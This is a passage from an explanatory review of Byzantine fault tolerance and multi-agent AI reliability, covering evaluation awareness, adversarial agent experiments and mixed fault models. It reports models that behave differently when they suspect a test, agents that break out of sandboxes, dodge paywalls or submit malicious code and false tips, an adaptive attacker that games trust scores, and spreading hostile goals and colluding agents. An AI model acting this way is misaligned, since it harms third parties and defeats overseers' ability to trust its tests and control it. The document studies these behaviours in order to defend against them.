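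But a model can consider the possibility that it is in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still act as it would anywhere else. The figure also comes from one test of one model. More importantly, there is no comparable figure for real use. If Mythos 5.2 considers the possibility just as often during real work, this does not distinguish the two settings, and the test results may still apply to real use.

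A different measurement comes closer to showing how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge model found that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, 36% from Opus 5.5, 35% from Mythos 5.1 and 32% from Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about the direction or size of those changes.

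Suspecting a simulation can make a model look worse as well as better, because a model convinced that nobody real is at risk may attack a target it would otherwise leave alone. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% rate may therefore overstate how often they would harm a real target.

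The investigations of Mythos 5 make that excuse less convincing. Anthropic reran the original incident from various points, editing the evidence to make the environment look more real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. UK AISI studied a separate incident from July 2026, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated that scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning calls the situation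 a simulation.

Some evidence also shows that models change what they write when they think someone is watching. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was reading it. These findings concern what models disclose and don't show that their actions change too.

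XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how much of newer models' better behavior in tests comes from improved training and how much from awareness that they are being tested. Anthropic offers some evidence for training. When it added more exercises in good conduct to a model's training, the model became less prone to the biased reasoning seen in the incidents, at least on a test it had not trained on.

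Critics also object that if a bad result shows that an agent is dangerous and a good result shows only that it may be hiding something, no test could ever count in the agent's favour. In the four incidents it investigated, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. An agent that behaves well throughout testing in order to do harm later would be much more calculating. Defenders can point to case studies in which Anthropic describes agents that altered records or hid a code change, against a user's instructions. Those cases show that an agent can conceal something, but not that it can keep up a deception throughout testing.

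A company can also make tests harder to recognise. The payments team could slip test changes into the ordinary queue, in the same format as real ones, and have a trusted program block them if the agents approve. An agent that could not tell the two apart would have to behave well on both to pass. This method suits changes the company can safely imitate, but rare emergencies are harder to imitate convincingly.

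### Choosing without a defensible probability

Developers seldom put a number on the risk of hidden misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour "very unlikely". It supports this with several weaker claims, including that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely" and that the training methods make it "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately strong reasons can add up to a very strong one only if they do not share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may be aware of evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

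*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) sets out a rule from economics for choosing when no single probability is defensible. The decision-maker lists every probability they consider reasonable, works out the expected result of each option under each probability, and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best.

The rule fits a common pattern in how people bet. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or black. No single probability for the second urn can explain this, because red and black would both have to be less than 50% likely. A person who considers a range of mixtures and fears the worst one for each bet will choose this way.

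For the payments company, suppose reasonable estimates of the chance of an attack range from one in ten million decisions to one in 1,000. As before, the loss is $100,000, and protection costs $1.50 per decision and stops nine attacks in ten.

| Chance of an attack | Expected cost per decision, unprotected | Expected cost per decision, protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $0.01 | $1.50 |
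| 1 in a million | $0.10 | $1.51 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100.00 | $11.50 |

The worst expected cost is $100 without protection and $11.50 with it, so the company chooses protection under this rule. If the true chance is one in ten million, the company wastes about $1.49 on each decision, or $544,000 a year at 1,000 decisions a day. Only the least favourable estimate affects the choice, so one colleague's pessimistic but defensible estimate can determine it, however much reassuring data there is. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory does not specify which estimates to include.

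The rule would stop favoring protection if the company considered every probability reasonable, including certainty that an attack occurs and gets through. The worst cost would then be $100,000 without protection and $100,001.50 with it. Under such complete ignorance, a measure that only makes disaster less likely does not lower the worst cost. Byzantine protocols avoid this problem because they rule out the disaster altogether, as long as no more than f members are faulty.

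A less extreme approach comes from statistics. Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, studied data in which most measurements follow a familiar pattern and a small share ε may be wrong in any way at all. The combined distribution is

(1 − ε)P + εH,

where P is the familiar pattern and H can be anything. For a decision-maker who fears the worst H, the expected cost is

(1 − ε) × (average cost under P) + ε × (worst possible cost).

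If ordinary mistakes cost the payments company $0.20 per decision and ε is one in a million, the total is about $0.20 + $0.10 = $0.30. If ε is one in 1,000, the total is about $100.20. Measured performance still matters under this approach, because a second model whose ordinary mistakes cost $0.50 per decision is about $0.30 worse than the first at either value of ε. A company that looked only at the worst possible cost would see no difference between the two models.

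Huber's ε also differs from f in that it limits the share of occasions on which anything may happen, rather than the number of members that may do anything. Every copy of a model could fail at once on one of those occasions, so his approach can allow for shared failures that involve more members than a small f permits.

The weakness is that someone has to choose ε. Representative tests cannot justify a value below 3/N, and their results don't apply to situations unlike the tests. A company would have to base its choice on reports of attacks, who can reach its agents, and judgement. But the two sides could then argue about one number, and in the payments example they would only need to agree whether it was above or below the break-even rate of one in 60,000.

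### What measured rates can still settle

A fault model that allows any agent to do anything treats all AI models alike, which loses useful information because their measured rates of misbehavior differ widely. In November 2026, Anthropic tested how often its models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

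Even a designer who prefers Byzantine protocols needs such figures to choose f. If four agents worked in a similar setting and broke the rules independently at these rates, two or more would break them in about 0.6% of scenarios with Mythos 5.2 and about 51% with Mythos 5. In those scenarios, a protocol that tolerates one faulty agent would lose its guarantee. Four copies of one model may not fail independently, so the true figure for Mythos 5.2 could be far higher than 0.6%. The comparison still suggests that a limit of one faulty agent is much easier to defend for Mythos 5.2 than for Mythos 5.

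The low rate of violations for Mythos 5.2 may be partly due to its suspicion that it was being tested. In the most pessimistic case, suspicion prevented every violation in the runs where it arose, so all the violations came from the other runs. If suspicion arose in 43% of runs, the rate in the other 57% would be 3.1% / 0.57, or 5.4%, far below the 39% for Mythos 5. If it arose in 96% of runs, the rate in the other 4% would be 3.1% / 0.04, or 78%, twice the rate for Mythos 5. The 43% and 96% figures come from different tests, so neither result is an estimate. But the gap between the results shows that how we interpret the low rate depends heavily on whether merely considering that it might be in a test changes a model's behaviour. Opus 5.5 had nearly the same rate of violations as Mythos 5.2 with somewhat less awareness of tests, which is weak evidence that suspicion is not the main cause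 of the low rate.

Tests can also provide information about failures too rare to appear in them, because researchers can estimate how likely a model was to fail even on a trial it passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of the harmful response for each test query. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much larger than the rest, and the largest grows predictably as the number of queries increases.

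Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the riskiest query in a small sample to the riskiest in a larger one. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the harmful response, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 10⁻² chance. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so if the trend continues, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a one in ten chance. Jones and colleagues' forecasts held for behaviours such as help with dangerous chemistry, when the number of queries grew by up to 1,000 times.

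Wu and Hilton (2024) study a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. One of their methods, *importance sampling*, draws inputs likely to cause the unwanted output more often than they would normally occur, then corrects for the difference. If a tester makes suspicious requests 1,000 times as common as they really are, each failure on one of them counts as a thousandth of a failure. On small language models, importance sampling outperformed both plain sampling and methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity.

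These techniques weaken the first premise of the argument for worst-case design, because they can give more information about rare failures than the 3/N bound does. They weaken the second and third premises much less. A forecast from ordinary queries assumes that later queries come from the same source, but an attacker's queries do not. If a model behaves differently in tests than in deployment, the probabilities researchers measure in tests won't hold in deployment. Importance sampling still makes the tester search for dangerous inputs as an attacker would, and the failures it finds are worth fixing even if the estimated rate is wrong.

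### Failures without chance or conspiracy

Some failures of learned agents don't fit either side's account well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal.

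In one incident, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in its tip form, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). It claimed to have seen someone in the area who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The police site marked the tip as spam.

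The model completed a coherent task that it should not have chosen. This differs from the random error in the probabilistic models, where an agent aims at the right answer and occasionally misses. Similarly, an agent that looks for a way around a paywall fails because of the obstacle, so its failures will cluster wherever a rule blocks its task. An average over all tasks will understate the risk there. Such failures can also be common enough to measure. In the incident at UK AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%.

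But the cases also lack most of what makes a Byzantine enemy hard to defeat. Anthropic's October report describes no agents that conspired or told different stories to different recipients. A defence against equivocation would not have stopped the false tip. A vote among copies of Haiku 4.5 might not have stopped it either, since every copy would have worked from the same instructions, which did not forbid submitting forms. A program that blocked all form submissions would have stopped it without assuming anything about the model's motives.

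Both organisations responded to their incidents with that kind of barrier. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Both also kept measuring how the models behave, to see which restrictions they try to get around.

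## Experiments with hostile agents planted in teams

To test how a team of agents copes with a traitor, researchers usually instruct one or more members to cause trouble and measure how often the rest still succeed. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a few hostile agents can do the damage that worst-case design assumes. But they cover only the strategies that researchers try, while a Byzantine proof covers every strategy a traitor could follow. A result is therefore better evidence about the worst case when the attackers are more capable.

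### Traitors that stop a group from agreeing

*Can AI Agents Agree?* uses a game in which honest agents try to agree on a number. Each starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents send one another a number and a short justification, then vote to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No agent benefits more from one number than from another.

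Even without traitors, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Ordinary software could succeed in all of those runs in a single round, for example by having each agent adopt the smallest number it received. Both models were small, and Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Success also fell with group size, from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for sixteen.

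Some of these prompts warned that the group might contain traitors, although it had none. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it, and groups without the warning took half as long to agree. The gap may exaggerate the effect of the warning, because the prompt without it assured the agents that everyone was honest.

The researchers then added between one and four traitors to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The success rate fell further, almost always because the group ran out of time. Groups seldom stopped with conflicting numbers or with a number that no honest agent had started with. The traitors mostly harmed liveness and left safety intact. That sounds reassuring for the payments company, because a stalled change usually does less harm than a wrong one.

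However, the traitors' instructions partly explain this pattern. Their goal was to prevent the honest agents from agreeing, and a timeout counted as a win, so stalling was enough. They got no reward for steering the group towards a number of their choice. The honest agents' prompt may also have contributed. One line required all agents to propose the same number, which a single traitor can prevent, although another line required agreement only among the honest agents.

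These traitors were also much weaker than Byzantine ones. They followed a single strategy, had to send every recipient the same message, and could not forge or suppress messages. With 25 runs per setting, even a setting with no corrupted outcome could have a true corruption rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence. The evidence that traitors can block agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cannot corrupt it, since a traitor with more powers could stall the group at least as easily.

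### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, where teams of seven stayed accurate with six malicious members. That is 85.7% of the team, while the classical bound allows less than a third to be malicious.

Their method weights answers by confidence. Each agent answers a question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. In one version the agent writes down its own score. In the other, a probe reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether the answer is right. Each agent then adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than itself. Finally, the group chooses the answer r with the highest average confidence,

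(1/|A|) × Σ Cᵢ, summed over the agents i in A,

where A is the set of agents that support r and Cᵢ is the confidence of agent i. The number of supporters only breaks ties. One agent that answers "35" with a confidence of 0.9 therefore beats six that answer "40" with a confidence of 0.6.

In fully connected teams, where every agent can message every other, written confidence raised the agents' average accuracy on school mathematics from 70% to 90%. The probe raised it from 14.3% to 100%. On questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, written confidence raised accuracy less, from 25.7% to 30.0%, and it lowered accuracy in some other network shapes.

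The "malicious" agents were not told to do harm. In the tests of written confidence, the one honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the six malicious ones were GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. The prompts told both models that they were helpful assistants, and asked both to work step by step on the mathematics problems. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per task on which the weaker model was more likely to fail, but it still often succeeded. An average accuracy of 70% means that, on average, 4.9 of the seven agents were right before any discussion. If the honest agent was always right, about 65% of the malicious agents' answers were right too.

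In the tests with the probe, which had learned from earlier examples to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, all six malicious agents did start with wrong answers. But they were again just a weaker model, and the system could read their internal activity. An attacker who controlled the computer running an agent could send the system false readings.

The result does not contradict the 3f + 1 bound, which has to cover everything that faulty members might do. Agents that try their best and make mistakes are among the mildest cases. The questions also had answers that an honest agent could work out alone, such as how many flowers grow in a garden. Byzantine protocols exist for decisions that an agent cannot make alone, such as whether agent B received the same message as agent C, or which of two acceptable changes the others will apply first. The bound also concerns agreement among the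 correct members, which is trivial when six of seven members are malicious because only one correct member is left.

### Confidence that an attacker can fake

A real attacker could easily exploit the version with written confidence. If one agent claims a confidence of 1.0 and the honest agents report 0.9, all its neighbours adopt its answer. In a fully connected team of seven, a single liar can therefore make this version fail, whereas a plain majority vote fails only if at least four members support the wrong answer.

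Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, designed a protocol called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) to remove this weakness. It needs neither a leader nor a central vote counter. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours and uses its own model to score the answers it receives, ignoring any confidence the senders claim. It then discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to F of them, but only if they score below its own. F is the largest number of faulty neighbours it may have. The agent then revises its own answer using the rest. With F = 1, an agent that gives its own answer 0.8 and the others 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 discards only the last. In the tests, the agents repeated this for six rounds.

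The guarantees depend on how well connected the team is. Lee and colleagues require an *(F + 1)-robust* network, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. A fully connected team of seven meets this condition for F = 3, because the smaller of any two separate groups has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside the group.

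The condition guarantees that every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high, in that agent's judgement, as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. It also guarantees that information from at least one agent can still reach all the others, even after agents discard answers.

SAC can therefore tolerate three faulty members out of seven, while a Byzantine protocol under the 3f + 1 bound tolerates two. But SAC guarantees less, because the agents do not have to finish with the same answer, and a high score shows only that an answer convinced the agent that scored it. A persuasive wrong answer can pass one agent's filter, and if the honest agents are copies of one model, it may pass all their filters.

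Lee and colleagues tested SAC against the confidence-weighted vote in teams of seven. The attackers replayed a weaker model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table gives results for fully connected teams, each with four strong agents. Teams with one attacker also had two weak but honest members.

| Test | Attackers | Average strong agent before discussion | Team majority, confidence vote | Team majority, SAC |
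|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 1 | 81% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| Commonsense170k, 30 questions | 1 | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 74% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 | 3 | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

The confidence vote collapsed, as its design would suggest. SAC held up, but its teams were about as accurate as one strong agent working alone. On HMMT-25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the four strong agents were copies of GPT-5.6-sol, and all of them solved every problem before the discussion. A majority vote on the first answers would therefore have been right every time, whereas the team got about one problem in fifteen wrong after discussion under SAC. SAC also takes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, which is 91 calls per question for this team, compared with seven for a vote on the first answers.

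Discussion helped weak agents in some tests. On a larger set of mathematics problems, discussion in fully connected teams of small models raised weak members' accuracy from 42% to 55% and strong members' from 68% to 72%. SAC may therefore be useful when a company doesn't know which of its agents are good, though the company should first check whether counting independent votes works as well.

The attack in these tests targeted the older method. Because SAC ignores claimed confidence, the agents attacking it were in effect a weak model that kept giving the same kind of bad answer. None of them wrote a false solution designed to earn a high score from the other agents. Lee and colleagues acknowledge testing only one hostile behaviour, in teams of seven or nine. They also warn that an overconfident agent could score correct answers too low and discard them.

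### One stubborn agent

An attacker can also try to persuade the other agents. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team a randomly chosen wrong answer and told it to keep defending that answer and rebutting the others. They predicted the effect with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in a group.

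Let bᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i gives to an answer after t rounds, and sᵢ the probability it gave before the discussion. Its next opinion is

bᵢ(t + 1) = γsᵢ + (1 − γ)[αbᵢ(t) + (1 − α) Σ wⱼbⱼ(t)].

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its original opinion, and α is its reluctance to move from its current one. The weights wⱼ add up to 1 and set how much each teammate's opinion counts. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 initially thought a change was 20% likely to be safe and now thinks it is 40% likely. If the weighted average of its teammates' opinions is 80%, its next opinion is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.52.

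The agents discuss the question in ordinary language and report their probabilities each round, without calculating any of this. The researchers fit the equation afterwards. It accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in opinions, depending on the model and task. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it to only the earlier rounds, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds.

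An attacker that never changes its opinion has γ = 1. If the honest agents have γ = 0, meaning they keep no attachment to their initial opinions, they all eventually adopt the attacker's answer. This happens even if they give the attacker very little weight, because it is the only member that never changes its opinion.

Some attachment prevents a complete takeover. The equation can be solved for where opinions settle, using a quantity that measures how far an agent finally yields to its teammates:

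ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α).

In a fully connected team where the attacker's opinion has weight w, each honest agent's final opinion then depends on the attacker's for a share of

wψ / (1 − ψ(1 − w)).

With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, ψ is 2/3. In a team of four with equal weights, the attacker supplies a third of each honest agent's final opinion. We can also use the formula to calculate the effect of each of the paper's three remedies in this example.

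| Team | Attacker's share of each honest opinion | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents, equal weights | 33% | |
| Eight agents instead of four | 20% | Twice as many agents to run |
| More attachment to first opinions (γ = 0.5) | 11% | Agents also resist good arguments |
| Less trust in the attacker (w = 0.1) | 17% | Someone must find out whom to trust |

Abedini and colleagues tested six language models on common-sense questions and on choosing the right software tool. They kept only questions that the team answered correctly without an attacker, then counted how many honest agents switched to a wrong answer when an attacker was added. In teams of six, 33% of honest agents switched when all agents could talk to each other. The figure was 65% when the attacker was the central agent through which all messages passed, and 24% when it was an outer agent that could talk only to the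 central one. Companies that use one agent to coordinate the others are therefore most vulnerable if an attacker takes over the coordinator.

The researchers also tried to teach the team whom to trust. Before the discussion, the system's owner asked the agents ten warm-up questions with known answers and gave each agent a trust score based on its accuracy. The score appeared beside the agent's messages, and the prompt told the others to follow trusted teammates over a simple majority. The researchers then let the attacker adapt by answering the warm-up questions correctly and lying only afterwards. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

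| Model | No defence | Warm-up scores | Warm-up scores, adaptive attacker | Scores also updated later, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The defence worked well until the attacker adapted to it. It was then worse than no defence, because the scores led honest agents to believe the liar. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions repaired much of the damage. Even with these updates, the adaptive attacker did better against three of the five models than an ordinary attacker did against no defence. If an attacker lied about only one important decision, there would also be an 80% chance that the decision went unchecked.

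Of the attackers in the four studies, this one came closest to the worst case, because it exploited the defence it faced. Abedini and colleagues call it the worst case for the warm-up because it knows when the warm-up takes place. But it acted alone, kept to the discussion format and argued for an answer that someone else had picked at random. The defence also relies on an owner whom everyone trusts and who knows some of the right answers. Such an owner could avoid the problem by collecting the agents' votes before any discussion.

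### Hostile behaviour that spreads

The limit f has to cover every agent that turns hostile while the group is working, including those hijacked by other hostile agents. Counting only the agents an attacker can reach directly may therefore set f far too low.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, treat such spreading as an epidemic. In the simplest version of their model, one affected agent turns an average of

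R₀ = d × q

others. Here d is the number of agents that receive its work before it recovers or someone isolates it, and q is the chance that a recipient continues the harmful behaviour. If R₀ is below 1, outbreaks die out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R₀) agents, including the first. With d = 4 and q = 0.2, that is five agents. If R₀ is above 1, an outbreak can reach a large part of the population. With d = 4, this happens once q exceeds 0.25.

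Under this model, adding agents may not be a remedy. In a fully connected team, each hijacked agent can reach n − 1 others. If q is 0.1, a team of four has an R₀ of 0.3, while a team of thirteen, which could tolerate four faults under the usual bound, has an R₀ of 1.2. The formula is only a rough guide for such small groups, but it shows that extra members can make an outbreak more likely. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, extra members only weaken the attacker's influence, because the agents it persuades never become as stubborn as it is.

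Wu and colleagues gave agents an unfinished record of another agent's unsafe work and told them to continue it. Across 20 simulated workplace scenarios, four models carried out the harmful action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and in 40% to 95% of tasks that included such a record. The rates with the record were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a prompt asked for the same action directly. Agents that rarely start harmful work may therefore still often complete it after another agent has begun.

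At the lowest of those rates, a hijacked agent that passed its work to three teammates would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of compromising at least one of them, if they reacted independently. However, Wu and colleagues produced the records with a model whose refusals had been weakened, ran each scenario once per condition, and did not test whether the recipients would pass the behaviour on. They say the results do not demonstrate a cascade.

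Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether one agent in a team of six programming agents could spread a goal to the others. They gave that agent the goal and a drive to spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. An automated search had improved its instructions over successive generations, making it a stronger attacker than an agent with a single handwritten prompt. Harmless goals, such as protecting whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Goals spread much less when the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary.

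A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, and Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited". But warnings may also hinder cooperation, since agents in the number game agreed much less often when their prompts mentioned traitors. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so a company would have to measure both effects on its own team of agents.

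Other systems have proved more vulnerable. Chu describes an experiment in which one manipulated image, planted in a single agent, spread to more than a million others and overrode their safety rules. The attacker didn't need access to the channels between agents, because each compromised agent passed the image on in its normal messages.

Harmful behaviour has also grown outside experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep isolated began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that none of them alerted OpenAI, and that one agent justified continuing partly because its peers were doing it. A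 protocol that tolerates faults in fewer than a third of its members would have had no guarantee left. Wu and colleagues note that shared inputs or independent discovery could also explain how the agents came together, so the case does not prove that contagion alone was responsible.

Operators can reduce both parts of R₀. They can lower d by isolating agents and regularly resetting them to a clean state, and lower q by training agents to reject unsafe work that they inherit. In the payments team, a trusted vote counter would close the most obvious route, as long as the agents cannot also reach one another through shared files. Wu and colleagues found such routes between supposedly separate runs in some public testing systems.

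### From a tested attacker to the worst one

The worst-case harm is the largest harm that any strategy can cause. If H(a) is the average harm from strategy a, then

H(tested strategy) ≤ maximum of H(a) over all strategies.

The harm measured in an experiment is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, apart from sampling error. The trust score results show how far below the worst case it can be. With GPT-OSS-120B, the first attacker succeeded 2% of the time, while one that behaved well for ten questions succeeded 95% of the time. Running the first attack thousands more times would have given a more precise estimate of its own success rate, but would not have revealed that a different attack could do much better.

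A prompted traitor is also only as capable as the model it runs on. Some models may refuse the role or play it badly, and Abedini and colleagues assume that attackers and defenders reason equally well. A real attacker could use a stronger model or spend weeks practising against a copy of the team. Researchers could bring their tests closer to real attacks by letting attackers see the defence and search for ways round it.

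The experiments still allow a fair comparison of defences against the same attacker. For example, faked confidence defeated one method but barely affected another. A single successful attack also disproves any claim that a defence always works.

None of the four studies, however, tested an attacker that equivocates. *Can AI Agents Agree?* ruled out equivocation, and the attackers in the other three gave everyone the same answer. The experiments therefore don't measure how often language-model agents would equivocate to exploit a group smaller than 3f + 1, so operators have only the proof that a hostile agent could.

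## Models that separate hostile, erring and silent agents

Under the 3f + 1 bound, a team must be large enough to tolerate f faulty agents that all equivocate, although some may only err or fall silent. A *mixed fault model* sets separate limits for different kinds of fault. A designer can then run fewer agents, or tolerate more faults with the same number, but must assume more about how agents fail. Engineers have used such models since the 1980s. In 2026, He and Yu extended them to agents that follow the protocol but judge badly.

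### Silent parts and consistent liars

In 1988 Thambidurai and Park divided faults into three classes. A *benign* fault is one that every correct receiver can detect, such as a missing or malformed message. A *symmetric* fault delivers the same wrong value to everyone. An *asymmetric* fault, the classic Byzantine case, delivers different values to different receivers. In the payments team, an agent that times out has a benign fault, and an agent that sends all its colleagues the same mistaken "apply" has a symmetric one.

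Thambidurai and Park claimed that an algorithm with m + 1 rounds of messages could survive a asymmetric, s symmetric and b benign faults together if m was at least a and

n > 2a + 2s + b + m.

With only asymmetric faults and m = a, this reduces to the familiar n > 3a. Fewer processors are enough when most faults are simpler. Tolerating one asymmetric fault and two benign ones takes six processors, compared with ten if all three count as Byzantine. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, point out that under the purely Byzantine model, six processors tolerate only one fault, the same as four, and have more parts that can fail.

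Lincoln and Rushby also found that the 1988 algorithm was wrong. In that algorithm, a processor that receives nothing usable records an error mark, passes the mark on, and ignores all such marks when it takes a majority. Suppose one of five processors has to send a value to the other four but sends nothing usable, and one of the four receivers is a liar. The three correct receivers report error marks to one another, while the liar sends each of them a different value. Each correct receiver discards the error marks and keeps the only value left, the liar's, so the three end up disagreeing, and adding more processors doesn't prevent this.

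Thambidurai and Park published a proof of their flawed algorithm. Lincoln and Rushby then proved a repair by hand that was also incorrect, and got a correct version only by having software check every step of the proof. Each extra class of fault creates more combinations to check, so a protocol based on a mixed model can need fewer processors but contain a mistake that a plain Byzantine protocol would not have had.

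### Being up and being right

*UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) divides faults into only two classes, omission and *commission*. A commission fault is any fault other than an omission, including a wrong answer. The designer chooses u, the total number of faults the system must tolerate and keep working, and r, the number of commission faults it must tolerate and still give correct answers.

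The group size follows from the same overlap argument as the 3f + 1 bound. A quorum can contain at most n − u members, and the n − 2u members that two such quorums must share have to number more than r, so

n ≥ 2u + r + 1.

Setting r equal to u gives 3f + 1, and setting r to zero gives 2f + 1, as in a system that tolerates only crashes.

| Faults to survive | u | r | Members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
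| Three omissions | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Three faults, at most one of them a commission | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Three faults of any kind | 3 | 3 | 10 |

An operator who runs seven machines can therefore guard against one machine that sends false messages by adding an eighth. Clement and colleagues argue that this suits data centres because omissions are likely to be more common than commissions. The system stays safe however many omissions occur, although too many will stop it.

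They added their library to two widely used systems, a coordination service and a file system, that previously tolerated only crashes. The coordination service's throughput fell from 15,645 to 10,823 operations per second when 90% of requests were reads. The file system's read speed barely changed, from 746 to 717 megabytes per second, but its write speed fell from 238 to 167.

The saving is smaller for language-model agents, because a mistaken vote is a commission fault. If three of the payments agents might misjudge the same change, r must be at least three, and the bound returns to ten. Clement and colleagues expected one or a few unrelated commission faults. They warn that it may not be feasible to tolerate highly correlated ones, such as those caused by a software bug that lets an intruder control every machine.

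### Agents that contradict themselves

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, classify faults by the guarantee they threaten. A *deceitful* member sends conflicting messages that could lead others to contradictory decisions, so it threatens safety. A benign member never does this but may crash or send outdated messages, so it threatens liveness. ("Benign" is broader here than in the 1988 model.) Fully Byzantine members may do both. With t Byzantine, d deceitful and b benign members, and uncertain message delays, consensus is possible only if

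n > 3t + d + 2b.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that no protocol can manage with fewer, and their Basilic protocols meet the bound exactly.

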